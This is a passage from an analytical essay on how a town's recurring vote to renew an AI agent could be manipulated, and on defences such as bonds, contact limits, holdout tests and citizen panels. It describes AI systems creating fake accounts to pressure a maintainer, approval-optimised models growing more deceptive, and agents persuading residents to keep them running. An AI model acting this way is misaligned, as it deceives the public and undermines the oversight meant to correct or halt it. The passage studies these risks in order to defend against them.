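If identity checks work, fake residents cannot stake, but they can still fill the town's forum with praise. Real residents may take this apparent majority as evidence that the agent is worth having, which would raise their beliefs and valuations in the model.

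*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) argues that coordinated AI accounts could create a "synthetic consensus", in which many seemingly independent voices agree. This is a warning, not a measurement of how far such accounts move opinion. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) separates swarms that act with some autonomy from campaigns in which people use generative AI to run many accounts. The distinction matters for enforcement because the town could fine the deployer under ordinary rules against fraud if the deployer's staff ran the accounts, but would find it harder to assign blame if the agent created them unprompted.

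AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in October 2026 on a July test in which a model made fake accounts to pressure a software project's maintainer. AISI had advised caution about interpreting the incident, partly because the configurations it tested were not commercially available. The model also targeted one person who could approve a change, rather than an electorate. Still, the incident shows that simulated support from an agent is more than a theoretical possibility.

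Opponents could use the same methods. A rival company might fake many complaints to get the town's agent halted, and the definition of robustness would cover that too.

### Selection without intent

If an agent plans to win over its electorate, inspectors might detect that aim, but selection can also spread persuasive agents that have no such aim.

The deployer described earlier replaces refused agents in its fifty towns with copies of the survivors. If two versions work equally well, but one starts in five towns and wins renewal in 90% of months while the other starts in 45 and wins in 80%, the ratio of towns running the first to towns running the second grows by a factor of 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 a month. On average, the more popular version would be running in about 31% of the towns after one year and 65% after two. The compute formula strengthens the effect because it gives more compute to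 agents with more net support.

Researchers have observed this kind of selection in simulations, including those by Krueger and colleagues described earlier. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In simulated elections, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On simulated social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. Deception increased even when the models had instructions to stay truthful.

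Some evidence also comes from real people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues generated at least 12 replies at each turn of a conversation and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this raised the effect on opinion by 2.3 points. The procedure selected replies rather than agents, but it shows that filtering for approval can make a system more persuasive without giving it a new goal.

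The closest example outside the laboratory is the GPT-4o campaign, in which public support kept one model in service for about six more months. But this was a single case, and users weren't choosing among competing agents each month. The claim that recurring authorisation would produce persuasive agents remains theoretical, because nobody appears to have run such a scheme for long enough to test it.

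Tests of an agent's goals could find nothing wrong with either version in the fifty towns, so the town would learn more by asking how the deployer chooses which version to copy. It could require the deployer to base that choice on verified results instead of renewal rates, but the gate itself would still select for support every month.

### The defences in the 2026 model

Chandra and colleagues propose three defences, and they accept that these limit manipulation without solving it.

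One defence is to settle the bond, compensation and the forecasting market on verified outcomes rather than on how people feel about the agent. This defence acts only after residents have authorised the agent, because the gate doesn't use outcomes. It also penalises harm rather than influence, so the deployer of a charming agent that does nothing useful or harmful would never lose the bond.

The deployer that earns 50 from a month of running and has a 10% chance of losing a bond of 60 gains 50 − 6 = 44 on average from an extra authorised month. If persuasion raises the chance of authorisation from 50% to 80%, the deployer gains 0.3 × 44 = 13.2 a month on average. To remove that gain through the bond alone, the town would have to set the bond at 500, which would leave the deployer with no reason to run the agent.

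Verified outcomes help more in the next period, when residents can compare the agent's claims with what auditors found. This comparison helps only if the auditors are reliable. Chandra and colleagues note that the less credible the verdicts are, the more the decision depends on sentiment, and the more an agent can gain by manipulating that sentiment.

Another defence is to separate the agent's work from its governance. Chandra and colleagues' rules do not let the agent stake, so it can affect authorisation only through its verified outcomes. This restriction covers only moves in the formal game, so an agent could still praise itself during its ordinary work, such as when answering a question about ice.

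A town could take the separation further by having someone other than the agent write the monthly report, run the staking website and send reminders. The agent could also refer every question about the vote to the operator. Neutral reminders to all residents would address the one-sided turnout in the petition example. However, the agent's ordinary work would still be its best opportunity to influence people, because gritting a road well also advertises the agent.

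Under the third defence, a halt pauses the agent for a review with due process instead of shutting it down immediately. This mainly protects the agent, because the review gives the town time to discover that a rival faked the complaints. It doesn't help when voters are manipulated into keeping the agent running, because only a halt triggers the review.

A pause might still weaken earlier persuasion if it also stopped the agent's messages. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recontacted participants in one of their experiments after a month, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. But if users are attached to the agent, a pause could mobilise supporters who had never bothered to stake. GPT-4o's users organised because OpenAI had taken the model away.

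### Other options

Several other defences are possible. Nobody appears to have used any of them to protect a recurring public decision about an AI agent, but most have some precedent.

| Option | Closest thing anyone has tried |
|---|---|
| Limits on contact during the contribution window | Bans on campaigning just before elections, and an experiment that slowed an AI down |
| Disclosure | Labels on AI-written messages, in experiments |
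| Holdout groups who have not used the agent | Control groups in persuasion research |
| Delayed counting | Follow-up surveys of people whom an AI had persuaded |
| Minimum stakes | Minimum pledges on crowdfunding sites, for other reasons |
| Randomly chosen panels | Juries and citizens' assemblies, and advisory forums on AI |

India bans campaigning in the last 48 hours before polls close, and the town could likewise stop its agent from writing to residents while they stake. But the agent may have to run throughout that window, and a gritting agent needs to be able to answer residents in a frost. A milder rule could limit how much it writes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made an AI write at the speed and length of a human debater, about 50 words every 90 seconds. It then did no better than debaters the researchers had coached, but it still moved opinion by nearly 10 points. Restricting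 the agent to fixed replies such as "a lorry will arrive by six" would probably reduce its influence more than slowing it down.

Disclosure is easy, but the evidence suggests it may not make agents less persuasive. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in a study published in *Nature* that December knew a chatbot would try to persuade them. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris still moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Publishing a log of what the agent tells residents seems more useful, because auditors could check the agent's claims even if few residents read the log.

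The town could measure the agent's influence by giving everybody the same service, but sending the agent's usual messages to a random half of residents and bare factual notices to the rest. Any difference in valuations would then come from the messages. The operator could instead keep a random group from dealing with the agent and compare their valuations with everyone else's, but this would be a weaker test. The difference would include what users had properly learned from good service, and the holdouts would still drive on gritted roads and talk to their neighbours.

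Even this test could miss shifts large enough to change the decision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, researchers usually need about 16σ² / d² people in each, where σ is the standard deviation of valuations. If σ is 5, detecting a shift of 1 takes 400 people per group, while detecting a shift of 0.1 takes 40,000. The gate can respond to far smaller shifts than that when they are spread across many residents, so finding no difference in a town of 10,000 would not show that the town's decision was uninfluenced.

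Delayed counting relies on persuasion wearing off. The town could ask residents to confirm their stakes after a month and count only the confirmed ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted participants after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they could no longer detect an effect on a new decision about 4.5 months later.

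An agent that stays in contact can renew the effect, though. Suppose each month's messages add 10 points and 40% of the total survives to the next month. The effect builds up to 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. A silent month before the count would reduce it to about 7, but a delay would achieve nothing if the agent kept messaging. Waiting is also risky when an agent is doing harm, since new objections would have to wait for confirmation too. The town could reduce that risk by delaying only stakes in favour, but this would tilt the decision towards a halt.

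Minimum stakes would make it harder to recruit many barely interested people, but they have the drawbacks already described for residents just below the minimum and for those with small losses. In the donation experiment, the AI also increased the size of gifts, so an agent could still get some people over the minimum by persuading them to stake more.

Randomly chosen panels have the longest history outside AI, and interest in using them for AI is growing. In October 2026, Frazier interviewed Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, about this use in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*. The forum of 503 people described at the beginning also deliberated about agents, but it had no power to stop one.

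A panel could hear evidence from both sides and question auditors for several days, which most residents would never do. The town would have to keep the agent away from the panel's members, because in the experiments with expert persuaders, 48% of people who at first opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. A panel drawn from a town that the agent has already influenced will start with the same induced valuations as everybody else, so its independence depends on how much the evidence changes members' minds.

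Panels also make mistakes by chance. If 55% of residents would oppose the agent after hearing the evidence, a panel of 101 would have a majority in favour about 16% of the time. In a town of 10,000, the cold-store owner would have a 1% chance of being on the panel, so she would depend on others to take her loss into account.

The town could require approval from both the gate and the panel. An agent that had made many residents slightly more favourable to it would also have to withstand several days of scrutiny by people it couldn't contact. This seems the most promising combination for starting an agent or greatly increasing its budget, where a delay does little harm. For routine monthly renewals it would be slow and expensive.
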